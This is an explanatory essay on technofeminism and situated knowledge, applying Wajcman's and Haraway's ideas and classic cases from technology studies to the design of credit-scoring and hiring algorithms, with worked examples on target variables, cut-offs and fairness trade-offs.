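# Technofeminism and situated knowledge in the study of lending and hiring algorithms

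## What does it mean to say that society shapes a technology?

Technofeminism and situated knowledge are two frameworks from feminist research on science and technology. The sociologist Judy Wajcman, who set out technofeminism, wrote in *Feminist theories of technology* (2010) that technology is "both a source and consequence of gender relations", meaning the patterned differences in work, money, power and expectations between women and men. Situated knowledge comes from the feminist theorist of science Donna Haraway, who holds that people always know things from a particular, limited position, and that their knowledge is more objective when they are accountable for that position. Researchers have applied both frameworks to automated decision systems, meaning software that scores, ranks or decides about people, either alone or as advice to a human. Lenders use such systems to decide who gets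 a loan, and employers use them to decide whose application a recruiter reads.

Both frameworks conflict with the idea that a technology comes from outside society, finished and neutral. Sociologists of technology had been criticizing that idea since the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary that critics now apply to software comes from their work on bicycles, refrigerators and machine tools.

### Technological determinism and the social shaping of technology

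Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to a remark by Karl Marx that tied the hand-mill to feudal society and the steam-mill to industrial capitalism. A more recent version of determinism treats Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a microchip, as if it were a law of nature that drives everything else.

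In their *Introductory essay*, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) separate two determinist beliefs. The first, a theory of society, is that new machines cause social change. MacKenzie and Wajcman think this is partly right, and their example is the stirrup. The historian Lynn White credited it with creating feudalism, because a rider with stirrups could fight at full force without falling off, and only a society organised around landed warriors could pay for the horses, armour and training. But the Anglo-Saxons had no feudal system before the Norman Conquest, whether or not they had stirrups. The stirrup mattered, but so did the decline of trade, the availability of land to seize and much else.

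Determinism is also a theory of technology, which holds that machines change because science advances or because one machine leads to the next. MacKenzie and Wajcman reject this theory much more firmly, partly for the political reason that people who believe it ask how to adapt to the next machine and stop asking which machine to build. Borrowers hear this theory when they are told that lending is "going algorithmic", as if nobody had decided on it.

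On the rival view, called the social shaping of technology, social relations and choices influence what people build, how it works and how they use it. Pittinsky (2019), in *The Social Shaping of Technology (SST)*, credits the phrase to a collection that MacKenzie and Wajcman edited in 1985, with the subtitle *How the Refrigerator Got Its Hum*. The hum is that of the electric refrigerator, which once had a gas-powered competitor. According to Wajcman's *TechnoFeminism* (2004), the two worked equally well and the gas model had advantages for the household, but its makers lacked the money that General Electric had to develop and sell the electric one.

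A determinist can reply that such accidents stop mattering in the long run and the best technology wins. MacKenzie and Wajcman answer that "best" depends on who is judging, since a machine that suits an employer may not suit the workers. They also point to path dependence, in which engineers improve the technology people have already adopted, so an early lead can become a real superiority. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout kept typewriter keys from jamming and stayed in use after the typewriter. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that a clearly better rival has many ways to break in, for instance by selling below cost at first, and MacKenzie and Wajcman concede that the evidence for faster keyboard layouts is ambiguous. Only a more modest version of the argument holds up, which is that when nobody is sure which alternative is better, it is safer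 to keep improving what one already has. A bank with a working credit score is usually in that position.

In this literature, the "social" factors that shape a technology can include a business plan as well as gender, class or race. James Finley, who patented a suspension bridge in the early nineteenth-century United States, set the sag of the cables at between a sixth and a seventh of the span. He chose this ratio because it simplified the calculations for the craftsmen he wanted to pay for the patent, not because the laws of mechanics made it the best one.

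Gender can also shape a technology through cost calculations, even if nobody mentions it. Employers typically pay men more than women, so a machine that replaces a man's work pays for itself sooner than one that replaces a woman's. An engineer who judges machines by the wages they save will therefore have more reason to build those that replace men's work, even without holding any view about women. MacKenzie and Wajcman propose this mechanism as a subject for systematic study, so it is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding.

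### Interpretative flexibility and inscription: the bicycle

The social construction of technology is an approach closely related to social shaping. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) begin with the groups for whom an object means something and ask what problem each group has with it. Their main case is the bicycle.

In the 1870s and 1880s the standard bicycle was the high-wheeled "Ordinary", later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its riders were well-off, daring young men who rode mainly for sport. Women were not supposed to ride it and rode tricycles instead. In 1885 a magazine advice column assured a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. What one group found thrilling, another considered improper. Interpretative flexibility means that different groups can understand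 and use the same technology in different ways. Pinch and Bijker extend the idea to design, arguing that engineers could and did build the bicycle in many forms, no one of which was best.

The air-filled tyre shows how such differences end. Dunlop and its other backers offered it as a cure for vibration on small-wheeled machines. Sporting cyclists on high wheels did not think vibration was a problem, most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, and the public laughed at how it looked. But when it was fitted to a racing bicycle, it beat every other tyre on the track, and soon all serious racers used it. The sceptical cyclists accepted the tyre because it made them faster, though they still did not see vibration as a problem. Pinch and Bijker add that speed on a race track was not the natural test of a bicycle, just as a Formula One result is not a guide to the family car.

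Inscription describes the same process from the designer's side. It refers to the assumptions about users and uses that designers build into a technology. The sociologist Madeleine Akrich developed the term in a chapter of a collection edited by Bijker and Law (1992), *Shaping Technology/Building Society*. On Akrich's account, designers imagine people with particular tastes, skills and motives, and shape the object to suit them. Like a film script, the object sets out roles for its users. The high-wheeler had a role for an athletic rider in trousers. By 1890 a reviewer at a London cycle show was remarking on how many of the new low "safety" bicycles came in versions for ladies. Manufacturers had started to imagine a different rider and changed their designs to match. Users can still refuse the role or invent another, so Akrich insists on comparing the user the designer imagined with actual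 users.

Scholars disagree about how far the groups' opinions determine whether a technology works. Bijker has written that machines work because relevant social groups have accepted them. MacKenzie and Wajcman think this underplays the material world, and they prefer the word "shaping" because "construction" can suggest that nothing solid is there. Some of the bridges built to Finley's patent fell down, whatever anyone believed about them. The same caution applies to software, since a credit score that predicts badly will lose a bank money however much its managers like it.

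### How people build a credit score or a résumé screen

Most scoring systems result from the same sequence of steps. The table lists typical options for a bank scoring loan applicants and a firm ranking job applications.

| Step | Credit score | Résumé screen | What people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Borrower falls 90 days behind within a year | Recruiter invited the applicant to interview | Which recorded outcome will stand for "good" or "bad" |
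| Past cases | Loans the bank made in the last five years | Old applications and what recruiters did with them | Which years, places and people to include |
| Features | Income, debts, time in job, missed payments | Job titles, degrees, skills, gaps between jobs | Which facts to record, and in what form |
| Training | Software computes a weight for each feature | The same, often at an outside vendor | The type of model and the measure of error, but not the weights |
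| Cut-off | Refuse if predicted risk is above 10% | Pass on the top 50 of 1,000 | The number |
| Use by staff | Loan officer reviews borderline cases | Recruiter reads down the list | Whether to follow the score, and who may overrule it |

The target variable is the outcome a model is trained to predict. It is a stand-in, because no database has a column for "creditworthy" or "good employee". A bank has payment dates, and it could choose to predict late payment, final default, or the profit it makes on each customer. These choices favour different people, since someone who often pays late and is charged for it may be quite profitable. An employer that predicts past interview invitations gets a model of its recruiters' past decisions, including any mistakes. If it predicts performance ratings, it gets a model of what supervisors wrote down. The choice of target settles which problem the system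 has to solve before anyone measures how well it solves it, much like the move from vibration to speed in the story of the tyre.

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. It has no repayment outcomes for the applicants it refused, so the model is trained only on those whom earlier rules let through, and more computing cannot supply the missing outcomes. Likewise, a model meant to predict performance at work has no outcomes for job applicants whom nobody hired.

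A proxy is a recorded feature that stands in for something else, intentionally or not. Formal employment, for example, may stand in for gender even when the model receives no information about gender.

Training is the step that looks most like a machine following its own logic. In a common and simple type of model, logistic regression, the software multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

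z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the applicant's features, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A second formula, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1, such as the probability of default. At first the weights are arbitrary. The software compares its predictions with what happened in past cases, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until further shifts stop helping. Engineers then test the model on cases they held back. People choose the target, the cases and the list of features before this process begins, so the result is objective only in the limited sense that nobody picks the weights by hand.

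The cut-off turns a probability into a decision. Suppose a lender earns £100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £900 on one that goes bad. With a default probability p, the expected profit is 100(1 − p) − 900p, which is positive only when p is below 10%. If the lender can recover more from defaulters and loses only £400, the break-even point rises to 20%, and an applicant with a 15% risk is now approved instead of refused, though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. A lender that wanted to grow quickly, or to reach people whom other banks turn away, might set the cut-off above break-even and accept the loss.

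Staff can undo all of this or reinforce it. A recruiter who reads the whole list treats the ranking as advice, but if she opens only the first page, the ranking determines which applicants get considered, even if company policy describes it as a recommendation.

Instead of training their own model, some employers give the résumés to a general-purpose language model along with written criteria. That model's developer has already made most of the choices about data and training, for purposes that had little to do with the vacancy, but the employer still chooses the criteria, the cut-off and what recruiters do with the result.

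### Unequal effects, built-in assumptions and intent

Someone who calls a lending or hiring system sexist may mean that women do worse under it, that its design assumes a certain kind of life, or that its makers wanted to keep women out. People often treat these as the same claim, though any of them can be true while the others are false.

Akrich's fieldwork on a solar lighting kit shows how design decisions can be technically sensible and still make a device hard to use. A French government agency promoted the kit for use in poorer countries. Its designers used non-standard plugs and sealed batteries to prevent tampering. They kept the wires to a fixed, short length because longer ones would reduce performance, and they left out a separate switch because users might get into the circuit through it. In African villages, the kit did not fit rooms of different sizes, and shops outside the capital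 did not stock the batteries or the tubes. The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach. The contractor barred local electricians from repairing the kit and promised to visit twice a year.

As a result, users lost control of their own lighting. The design rested on the assumption that users would be docile and leave the kit alone. Akrich reports that nobody had set out to exclude anyone. The designers' clients were the agency and the government that received the gift, and they wanted a kit that could not fail. Akrich did not see the significance of the plugs before leaving Paris, and recognized it only after watching people use the kit. That is a reason to doubt that anyone can find the assumptions in a scoring system by reading its documentation alone.

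People can also shape a technology deliberately without getting the result they wanted. Wajcman retells the historian David Noble's study of automatic machine tools in the post-war United States. Engineers could build a machine that recorded and replayed a skilled machinist's movements, or one that ran on a program written by a technician. Managers and suppliers in the aerospace industry suppressed the recording method to depend less on unionised craft workers. But they found they still needed skilled machinists to run the programmed machines well.

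A bank whose loan application asks for payslips assumes that a reliable income comes from a formal employer. It may ask for them only because they are cheap to check. Whether women do worse depends on who applies. If many women in the area earn their living informally and apply anyway, the bank will refuse more of them. If the women who apply have payslips as often as the men do, approval rates may be equal even though the assumption remains, and the bank's figures will not include women whom the requirement deterred from applying.

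Unequal effects, intent and built-in assumptions require different evidence. To show an unequal effect, a researcher compares outcomes for women and men, which is possible only if somebody recorded gender. To show intent, a researcher needs memos, testimony or a pattern of decisions that has no other good explanation. Built-in assumptions are the hardest to show. Pinch and Bijker's method is to look for the groups that had a say in a design, which in historical work means the groups that the documents mention. MacKenzie and Wajcman object that women, ethnic minorities and manual workers may have been shut out so completely that they left no trace, and that it would be foolish to conclude from an all-male record that gender played no part. The objection is fair, but if an all-male record cannot count against the claim that gender shaped a design, the claim needs other support, and MacKenzie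 and Wajcman admit that they have no formula for finding it.

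## What does technofeminism say about gender and technology?

The central claim of Wajcman's *TechnoFeminism* (2004) is that gender and technology shape each other. People build existing gender relations into machines, and by working with those machines they learn what counts as masculine or feminine. Wajcman proposed this as a middle course between feminists who rejected modern technology as a tool of male rule and feminists who expected the internet to set women free. The book also offers one way to find the women missing from an all-male record. Researchers who look only at inventors and managers find few women, but they find more when they follow a machine to assembly lines, shops and kitchens. They can then compare the designers' assumptions about women with what women did with the machine.

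### Technology as patriarchal

Liberal feminists of the 1970s thought science and technology were neutral and wanted more women to enter them. Wajcman objects that this view treated women's upbringing and ambitions as the problem. A scientific career required years of unbroken study and research, which suited people who had someone else to look after their children, and nobody asked men to change in return.

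Radical feminists located the problem in technology itself. In the 1980s a network called FINRRAGE campaigned against in vitro fertilisation and genetic engineering, which its members saw as men's attempt to take control of reproduction. One opponent, Maria Mies, argued that it made no difference whether men or women controlled these techniques, because domination was part of the techniques' logic. Wajcman thinks these critics were right to link fertility treatment to research on embryos, but underestimated how many women would want the treatment and how far that demand would drive its development. They also tended towards essentialism, the belief that women or men share a fixed nature, and saw women as naturally nurturing and peaceful.

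Socialist feminists such as the sociologist Cynthia Cockburn studied work. Her book *Brothers* (1983) describes how British typesetters responded to new machines. The men kept unskilled women out by fighting for the sole right to use the new equipment, rather than trying to stop mechanisation. Employers chose the typewriter's QWERTY keyboard over the traditional typesetting one to weaken the men's craft and let in women on lower pay. The printers saw the loss of their old machines as an insult to their manhood as well as a threat to their wages.

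Wajcman places her own earlier book, *Feminism Confronts Technology* (1991), close to this tradition and criticises it on the same grounds. She says the book described men shaping technology and women living with the results, and paid too little attention to what women did for themselves.

### Cyberfeminism

Cyberfeminists reacted against this gloom. The British writer Sadie Plant and VNS Matrix, an Australian group of artists, coined the word "cyberfeminism" in the early 1990s for the view that digital networks would free women from male control. Plant accepted that industrial machinery had been patriarchal, but thought computers rewarded communication and adaptability more than muscle, and that women had more of both. The title of her book *Zeros and Ones* refers to binary code. Western thought had treated man as the "one" and woman as the "zero", a mere lack, but computers need zeros as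 much as ones.

Other writers hoped that people would leave gender behind when they went online, because nobody there could see their bodies. In a popular story retold by the theorist Allucquère Rosanne Stone, a woman in a chat room mistook a male psychiatrist for a female colleague. He began to log on as "Julie", a disabled woman in New York, and many women confided in him. For Stone, this showed that an identity can be separated from a body. Wajcman draws the opposite conclusion, because the women confided in Julie believing she was a woman, disabled women were the first to suspect her, and many felt betrayed when they learned the truth. Wajcman herself points out that the story mixes fact and fiction, so it is weak evidence for either reading.

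The objections to Plant are stronger. Plant describes women as naturally fluid, intuitive and good at doing several things at once, which is a more optimistic version of the radical feminists' essentialism. And if the internet is feminine whoever owns and runs it, nobody needs to campaign for change. Wajcman adds that most women at the time used the internet for work e-mail, and that the sites American women visited most were for shopping or health advice. She concludes that the pessimists and the optimists both made the mistake of expecting technology to settle a question that people have to settle through politics.

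### The argument, step by step

Wajcman's own argument starts from the fact that no machine works alone. A washing machine needs electricity, water, drains and somebody to do the laundry. Wajcman borrows here from actor-network theory, an approach associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour, which studies people and things as parts of one network. Things help keep society in order. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers who would ignore the speed limit.

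Gender relations then affect who gets a place in the network and what that place is. When engineering became a profession in the late nineteenth century, engineers built it around formal qualifications and an ideal of manliness. The older term "useful arts" had covered needlework as well as metalwork, but by the 1930s "technology" meant applied science. Cockburn later studied clothing factories, mail-order warehouses and hospital X-ray departments that had brought in computerised equipment. According to the historical survey *Gender and Technology*, she found women operating the new machines in all three, but none managing, developing or maintaining them. In Britain in 2007, women held fewer than one in five professional and managerial jobs in information technology, electronics and communications. The pattern is not universal. Wajcman notes that women are well represented among computer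 science students in Malaysia.

Leaving people out of the design process can affect a design, because it will lack what they would have asked for. Wajcman's example is Aramis, an abandoned Paris transport project that was to carry passengers in small separate cabins. Latour wrote a book about why it failed, and almost everyone who speaks in it is a man. Wajcman points out that women make shorter and more complicated journeys, often with shopping and children, and face more harassment on public transport. A small cabin shared with a stranger is a poor design for them, and she suggests that this may help to explain the resistance to Aramis. But she gives no evidence that any passenger objected on those grounds, and on Latour's account the project ended when its backers lost interest.

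Designers who have not met their users have to imagine them, and they build that picture of the user into the product. Wajcman treats selling and using the product as a continuation of design. Advertisers, shop staff and buyers can confirm the designers' picture or replace it.

The use of a technology affects what people regard as masculine or feminine. The economic historian Avner Offer was puzzled that time-saving appliances were not directly linked to the hours people spend on housework. Rising standards partly explain this, as Offer acknowledged. Wajcman adds that housework is one way women show that they are good wives and mothers, so saving time on each task does not remove their reason for doing more housework.

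The contraceptive pill, a case Wajcman takes from the historian Nelly Oudshoorn, is firmer evidence of this feedback. The biologist Gregory Pincus, who led the research team, could have given the pill's users a menstrual cycle of any length. He chose twenty days of pills a month to imitate what he regarded as the normal cycle. Women's cycles naturally vary, but all users of the pill now have a regular four-week cycle. The scientists had assumed that women were basically alike, and their product made women's bodies more alike.

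### The microwave oven

In *Gender and technology in the making* (1993), Cockburn and Ormrod applied most of these steps to a single product, the microwave oven, which they followed from the design office through the factory and the shop to the kitchen.

The microwave oven was developed from military radar, and the US navy used it to prepare food in submarines. As Wajcman retells the study, manufacturers who turned to the home market imagined a man, probably single, heating up ready-made meals. They sold the oven as a "brown good", the trade term for hi-fis, televisions and video recorders, and shops displayed it beside them. It sold badly, and the manufacturers then changed both the product and the customer they had in mind. The microwave became a "white good", like a fridge or a washing machine, for a housewife who still wanted to cook, and shops moved it to another section.

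The engineers and managers who designed the microwave oven were men who had little to do with cooking. Women assembled it. The firm also employed a few women as home economists because it needed people who knew how food behaves. These women considered their work a kind of engineering or science, but the engineers did not, because women were supposed to know how to cook anyway. Wajcman takes the lack of attention to browning as evidence of how little influence the home economists had. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because microwaves mainly heat the water in food and a damp surface does not get hot enough to brown, so a team of cooks would have faced the same problem. But engineers can add a grill, and how soon they do so depends on whose complaints they take seriously.

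Gender also influenced how retailers sold products. They presented brown goods as clever machines that took skill to handle, and white goods as useful and simple. By that convention, moving the microwave from brown goods to white goods meant presenting it as a simpler machine. Cockburn and Ormrod found it hard to say where marketing staff stopped describing their customers and started creating or controlling them.

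Wajcman presents the microwave as a technology that women took over in a way its designers had not foreseen. By her own account, though, the first marketing plan failed, the manufacturers repositioned the oven, and women then bought it, so it is not clear how much of the change came from women's initiative and how much from poor sales to men. In either case the designers had imagined the wrong user, and the oven, like the bicycle, had interpretative flexibility. But it ended up with the person who was already doing the cooking. Wajcman sees a larger effect in the combination of microwaves, ready meals and takeaways, which women used to cut the time they spent on domestic work. She suggests that this may have helped to open public life to them.

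### The typewriter, the smart house and the telephone

The typewriter is an example of a machine and an occupation acquiring a gender together. Wajcman draws here on the historian Delphine Gardey. Office jobs had belonged to men until Remington began selling typewriters in the United States in the 1870s. The company happened to make the first models in its sewing-machine workshops, so they had cast-iron tables and a pedal to return the carriage. People also compared the keyboard to a piano's. These resemblances made typing look suitable for educated young women, who were expected to sew and play the piano, just as journalists were promoting respectable office jobs for them. Male stenographers gradually disappeared. About a century later, men returned to the keyboard with the arrival of the personal computer. They could not have taken up typing again so easily if the keyboard itself had made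 it women's work.

The smart house is an example of inscription. Prototypes such as the "House of the Future" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology controlled heating, lighting, security and entertainment, but did little about housework. Wajcman concludes that the designers had imagined a customer like themselves, a man who enjoyed gadgets. A rival explanation is that they automated what was easy. Wajcman herself says that household tasks are hard to mechanise because they are so varied. Robot vacuum cleaners, which she thought people would buy, have since become common, so the neglect of housework was at least partly an engineering problem.

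Men from the telegraph industry intended the telephone for business, but women took it up to talk to friends and relatives. Wajcman sees something similar in the mobile phone, which also began as a business tool and is now used by many women for safety and to keep in touch with their families. A mother can now look after her children from the office, though this brings domestic demands into hours that used to be free of them. Users can adopt a technology for purposes its designers didn't intend without changing the division of labour at home.

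### Does technofeminism keep something fixed after all?

Keith Grint and Steve Woolgar (1995), in *On Some Failures of Nerve in Constructivist and Feminist Analyses of Technology*, accused feminist researchers of not following their own argument through. These researchers deny that a machine has effects by its own nature, but they also say that designers build masculinity into it, and they then treat that masculinity as a lasting property of the machine. Grint and Woolgar argue that what a machine is and does always depends on somebody's interpretation, so no machine is masculine in itself.

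Rosalind Gill objected in *Power, Social Transformation, and the New Determinism* (1996) that treating every account of a machine's effects as one more interpretation leaves researchers with little to say about power. They then have difficulty explaining why some people can get their interpretation accepted, or why anyone should change a design that harms people.

Gill's argument is stronger where an object's physical properties limit what people can do with it. Villagers could not lengthen the wires of Akrich's solar lighting kit by reinterpreting them. Wajcman makes the same reservation in a note. But Grint and Woolgar's criticism does show that it is careless to call an object itself male. It is safer to say that a design makes some uses easy and others difficult for particular people.

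Catharina Landström (2007), in *Queering Feminist Technology Studies*, made a different criticism, that these studies treat gender as stable while technology varies. In her account, researchers take women and men as already defined groups and use them to explain what happens to the machine. The microwave study, at least as Wajcman retells it, fits this description quite well, because the oven's identity changes while the housewife's stays the same.

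Wajcman agrees in principle that gender is not fixed. She follows the philosopher Judith Butler in holding that gender is something people must keep doing, and she argues that gender identities and technologies take shape together. Yet she also writes that feminist analysis sometimes has "no choice but to invoke interest explanations". Explaining a design by men's interests assumes that men and their interests existed before the design.

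The two positions are compatible if they describe different lengths of time. People approach each new machine with what they learned from the last one, so a researcher can reasonably hold gender constant while studying a single episode. Typing passed from men to women and then to everybody over a century, but in the few years a firm takes to launch a product, the product will change and gender will hardly seem to. Landström's criticism therefore weakens the case studies more than the theory, and it is a warning to anyone who studies a single piece of software over a year or two.

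### Gender, race and class

By the late 1980s, Black and postcolonial feminists were objecting that "women" in feminist writing often meant white women in rich countries. Intersectionality is the idea that gender, race, class and other divisions combine, so examining each separately cannot explain a person's position. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term in 1989, in work on Black women whose discrimination claims American courts had split into separate questions of sex and race.

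Suppose a lender receives applications from 400 white women, 100 Black women, 400 white men and 100 Black men. It approves 280 of the white women and 40 of the Black women, or 320 of the 500 women. It approves 264 of the white men and 56 of the Black men, or 320 of the 500 men. A check by gender alone would show equal approval rates of 64%, although the lender approved 70% of white women and 40% of Black women.

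Wajcman accepts that gender is not the only social hierarchy, and that its effects vary with class, race, nationality and much else. Her main illustration is the mobile phone, which means different things to people depending on their place in the network that makes and uses it. A young woman in the West may feel that her phone is a liberating extension of her body. Other women, mostly in poorer countries, do much of the low-paid work of assembling electronic goods. Phones also need the mineral coltan, which workers in Central Africa mined under near-feudal conditions, and fighting over it exposed women there to rape.

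Race can also enter a design in the way Wajcman describes for gender. She cites the film scholar Richard Dyer, who traced how photographers and chemists from the mid-nineteenth century adjusted film stock, lighting and developing until white faces looked right. Film-makers inherited those techniques, and when black and white actors appear in the same shot, the black actors usually look worse. The photographers and chemists had built an imagined user, or in this case an imagined face, into the equipment without needing to mention race.

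This answers the objection only in part. A strength of the argument about networks, absence and inscription is that researchers can apply it to divisions other than gender. But Wajcman still defines the common concern of feminists as the hierarchy between men and women, and gives no rule for deciding which division matters most in a particular case. A researcher who starts with gender may well end up analysing only gender, unless the data allow other comparisons.

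### From household machines to AI

In *Feminism confronts AI*, Wajcman and Young (2023) apply technofeminism to artificial intelligence, focusing largely on the workforce. They examine why women remain under-represented in technical work, how the digital gender divide extends from access to skills, and how men and women end up in different technical roles. According to Johnson's (2025) review of *Feminist AI*, the collection containing their chapter, they ask whose experience and knowledge go into systems that are treated as neutral. They also doubt that computer scientists can remove bias with an "objective" measure of fairness.

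That doubt is partly right, as a small example shows. A bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%. Of 100 women who apply, 50 are below that limit, and of 100 men, 70 are. If the bank applies the same limit to everyone, it approves 50% of the women and 70% of the men. To approve 60 of each, it has to refuse ten men below the limit and accept ten women above it. Both rules treat people equally in some respect, and no calculation can decide which respect should count. The numbers are not arbitrary, though, because once the bank has picked a measure, anyone with the data can check whether the bank meets it.

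Figures on who works in AI show whom the industry leaves out, but not what assumptions about women are built into any particular model. The microwave study was persuasive because Cockburn and Ormrod followed one product and looked at what each group did to it.

Wajcman's later work continues this theme. She led a project on women in data science and AI at the Alan Turing Institute from 2019 to 2025, according to her LSE profile, *Judy Wajcman*. St Hugh's College's *Feminism Confronts AI* (2024), the announcement for her October 2024 lecture in Oxford, summarizes her argument that the shortage of women in AI risks building existing inequalities into the technology and amplifying them. It also calls gender equality in AI leadership a question of how the world is designed and for whom, which assumes that more women in design would change the result.

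In an interview with Mallett (2025), *AI will be good for diagnostics, but not for educating kids*, Wajcman said she expected AI to improve people's lives in many ways. But she was disturbed that people fill their picture of the future with technology and leave out "a society and a politics that we would want".

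## What does situated knowledge say about objectivity?

Wajcman and Young ask whose experience goes into systems that people treat as neutral. Haraway, a biologist by training who became a historian of science and published a well-known essay on cyborgs in 1985, had already asked a more general version of that question about science. The main statement of situated knowledge is her *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988), which began as a conference commentary on a book by the philosopher Sandra Harding. Haraway argues there through metaphors and jokes more than through premises and conclusions, so any step-by-step version of her argument is partly a reconstruction.

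### A historical account of a real world

Haraway wants to hold two beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that all knowledge has a history. What biologists know about cells depends on the microscopes, funding and categories they have had, and with different ones they would know different things. The other is that there is a real world and some accounts of it are more faithful than others, even for people who live in very different circumstances.

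Feminists had good reason to want the first belief, because scientists had often presented claims about women's nature as plain fact. One way to contest such a claim was to show where it came from. Sociologists supplied a strong version of this method, and Haraway cites a collection co-edited by Pinch and Bijker as an example. At its most radical, the method treats science as a contest in persuasion. Haraway found this tempting and then alarming. She worried that treating physics as only a text would give feminists an excuse not to learn it. If they accepted the radical version, they also could no longer say that a claim about women is false, only that it serves somebody's interests.

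Other feminists held on to the second belief. Some adapted Marxist ideas about how workers come to understand the system they work in, and others wanted a more rigorous science that would catch sexist errors. Harding called the goal a "successor science". Haraway sympathised with both camps and compared feminists in the debate, herself included, to people trying to climb a greased pole while holding both ends of it.

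### The god trick and relativism

Haraway calls the claim to see everything from nowhere the "god trick". It comes most easily to people whose position is "unmarked", her term for a position that passes without comment. In an office that speaks of "applicants" and "women applicants", men are the default, and a man who works there can easily mistake his own view for the general one.

Haraway calls such claims irresponsible, meaning that nobody can call the speaker to account. Suppose residents say that a factory's waste is making them ill, and the company's scientist replies that the measurements are objective. If the scientist will not say where and when the staff sampled the river, nobody can check whether they sampled upstream of the factory or on a day when it was closed.

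Haraway thinks relativism, the view that every position is as good as any other, is the same trick as the claim to see from nowhere, though the two look like opposites. A relativist who tells the company and the residents that each has their own truth does not have to look at the river either. A person who declares all views equal also has to claim a place from which to compare them all.

One fair objection to Haraway is that few scientists claim to see from nowhere, since they publish their methods and margins of error. She partly agrees, writing that no working scientist acts on the textbook picture of objectivity and that only non-scientists, including a few trusting philosophers, believe in it. Her criticism therefore applies less to careful laboratory work than to the way people present results to outsiders. It still applies widely, including to much software, because the people who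 rely on a score seldom built the model.

### The argument from vision

Haraway bases her alternative on vision, a surprising choice because many feminists associated looking with detachment and control. She replies that nobody sees without a body or an instrument, and that each kind of body or instrument gives a different picture. She learned this partly by walking her dogs and wondering how the world looks to an animal with few retinal cells for colour and a large part of its brain devoted to smell. An insect's compound eye and a spy satellite's camera produce other pictures.

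Haraway's main example is a book that marked the centenary of the National Geographic Society. One chapter has colour pictures of the outer planets, and the next has pictures of immune cells and viruses inside the body. Technicians assembled the planet pictures from digital signals sent to Earth and enhanced the colours, and the cells could be seen only with lasers and electron microscopes, yet the pictures all look like snapshots. Haraway complains that the book celebrates this equipment while presenting the pictures as a direct view of what is there.

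Haraway's argument is roughly that an eye or an instrument responds only to some things and translates what it detects into another form, such as nerve signals or coloured dots. So a picture of Jupiter depends on Jupiter, but also on how people built the camera and processed the signal. Viewers can allow for this only if they know about it, for instance by not assuming that the planet is really that shade of orange. Describing the instrument therefore gives others what they need to correct the picture, which a person who claims unlimited sight withholds. Haraway concludes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision".

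That conclusion goes further than the argument. Describing an instrument, or even admitting its flaws, does not make it accurate. The argument does show that other people can find and correct errors more easily when they know where a claim came from.

A view can be broad and still be partial. A bank with ten years of loan records can find patterns that no single borrower could, but those records leave out the people it refused.

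### Joining partial views

If everyone sees only part of the world, people have to improve their knowledge by putting their views together. Haraway prefers to do this through translation that stays incomplete and open to challenge. She does not want the views added up, because that would require common units, and she expects the powerful to choose them. She uses the word "reductionism" for cases where one language becomes the compulsory standard for all translation, and compares its effect to that of money in trade.

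Suppose a bank finds that a third of the market traders in one town pay late every March. A trader explains that suppliers demand their money in March, and that everybody pays the bank by the end of April. The bank checks and finds that most of the late payers had paid by then, but one in twenty never paid. Both sides have learned something, and neither had to take the other's word for it. They may still disagree about whether a payment three weeks late should count against a borrower, and more data will not settle that.

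Haraway thinks such exchanges are possible because even one person doesn't have a single, complete point of view. A trader who is also a mother and a former bank clerk may see the same loan differently in each role. Because people are divided in this way, they can see together with somebody else without claiming to be that person. Haraway calls the result "partial connection", and uses the term to define what a scientific knower should aim for.

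Haraway also lists questions to ask about any way of seeing, including where people are looking from, what they are looking for, and who is blinded. Because the answers involve power, she holds that ethics and politics underlie disputes about what counts as rational knowledge, in physics as well as in sociology.

### The thing known as an active party

Haraway objects to treating what researchers study as passive material. Her objection is easy to accept in the social sciences, because people change their behaviour when they learn how they are judged. If a lender favours applicants with payslips, some traders will find a way to get them, and a payslip will no longer mean what it did in the old records.

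Haraway extends the point to nature, where it is harder to accept. Her example is primatology, the study of monkeys, apes and their relatives. Researchers in the field, many of them women, had revised the scientific picture of female primates, describing them as active in almost every respect. Haraway values the new accounts because they treat knowledge as a kind of conversation, in which the animals' behaviour can upset the researchers' categories, but she does not say that the accounts are simply true. For the world in general, she borrows the figure of Coyote, the trickster in Native American stories from the Southwest, to suggest that people can try to describe the world faithfully and still expect it to fool them.

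The idea that cells or planets are agents is doubtful if taken literally, and Haraway herself calls "agency" a clumsy category. For most purposes, it is enough to make the plainer claim that the world can fail to fit a theory, as it did when some of Finley's bridges fell down, and that researchers should not assume their initial categories are the ones that matter.

### Standpoint theory, strong objectivity and identity

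Several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with situated knowledge. The differences show up in a firm whose recruiters rank job applications.

Haraway does not object to checking for bias, but she wanted to go beyond showing bias, which had "proved too easy". An auditor who looks only for bias compares each recruiter with a neutral standard. If one recruiter marks women down, the auditor can spot it and the firm can correct it. But if every recruiter in the firm believes that a two-year gap in employment shows a lack of commitment, nobody will stand out and the auditor will find nothing wrong.

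Harding addressed this kind of case in the early 1990s with what she called strong objectivity. She argued that the usual checks in science catch errors that vary from one researcher to the next, but miss assumptions they all share. Scientists should therefore examine their own assumptions as critically as the evidence. To find those assumptions, they should start from the lives of people outside their group, who in this firm would include mothers returning to work.

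This starting point comes from standpoint theory, a family of views holding that inquiry beginning from the lives of subordinated groups can reveal what dominant groups miss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* describes how the theory's founders gave a special place to experiences of caring work. But a standpoint is more than a social position. *Feminist Epistemology* explains that theorists speak of a feminist standpoint rather than a women's standpoint because people have to struggle to reach it.

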